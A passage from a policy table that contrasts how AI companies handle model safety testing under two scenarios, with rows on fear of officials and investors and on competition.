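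| Fear of officials and investors | Reassuring results come out and alarming ones occasionally leak. Companies delay or change some models without explanation, and outside testers find that they have already fixed the worst problems. | Few results of any kind come out, and there is little to leak. Outside testers find basic problems, and companies begin work on them only afterwards. |
| Competition | Companies employ specialists who repeat the same tests on each major model for internal use. When a large customer or a foreign regulator asks for results, they have them ready. | Nobody has the job of running the tests. A request from a customer or regulator starts the first round of testing, or the company gives up the sale. |
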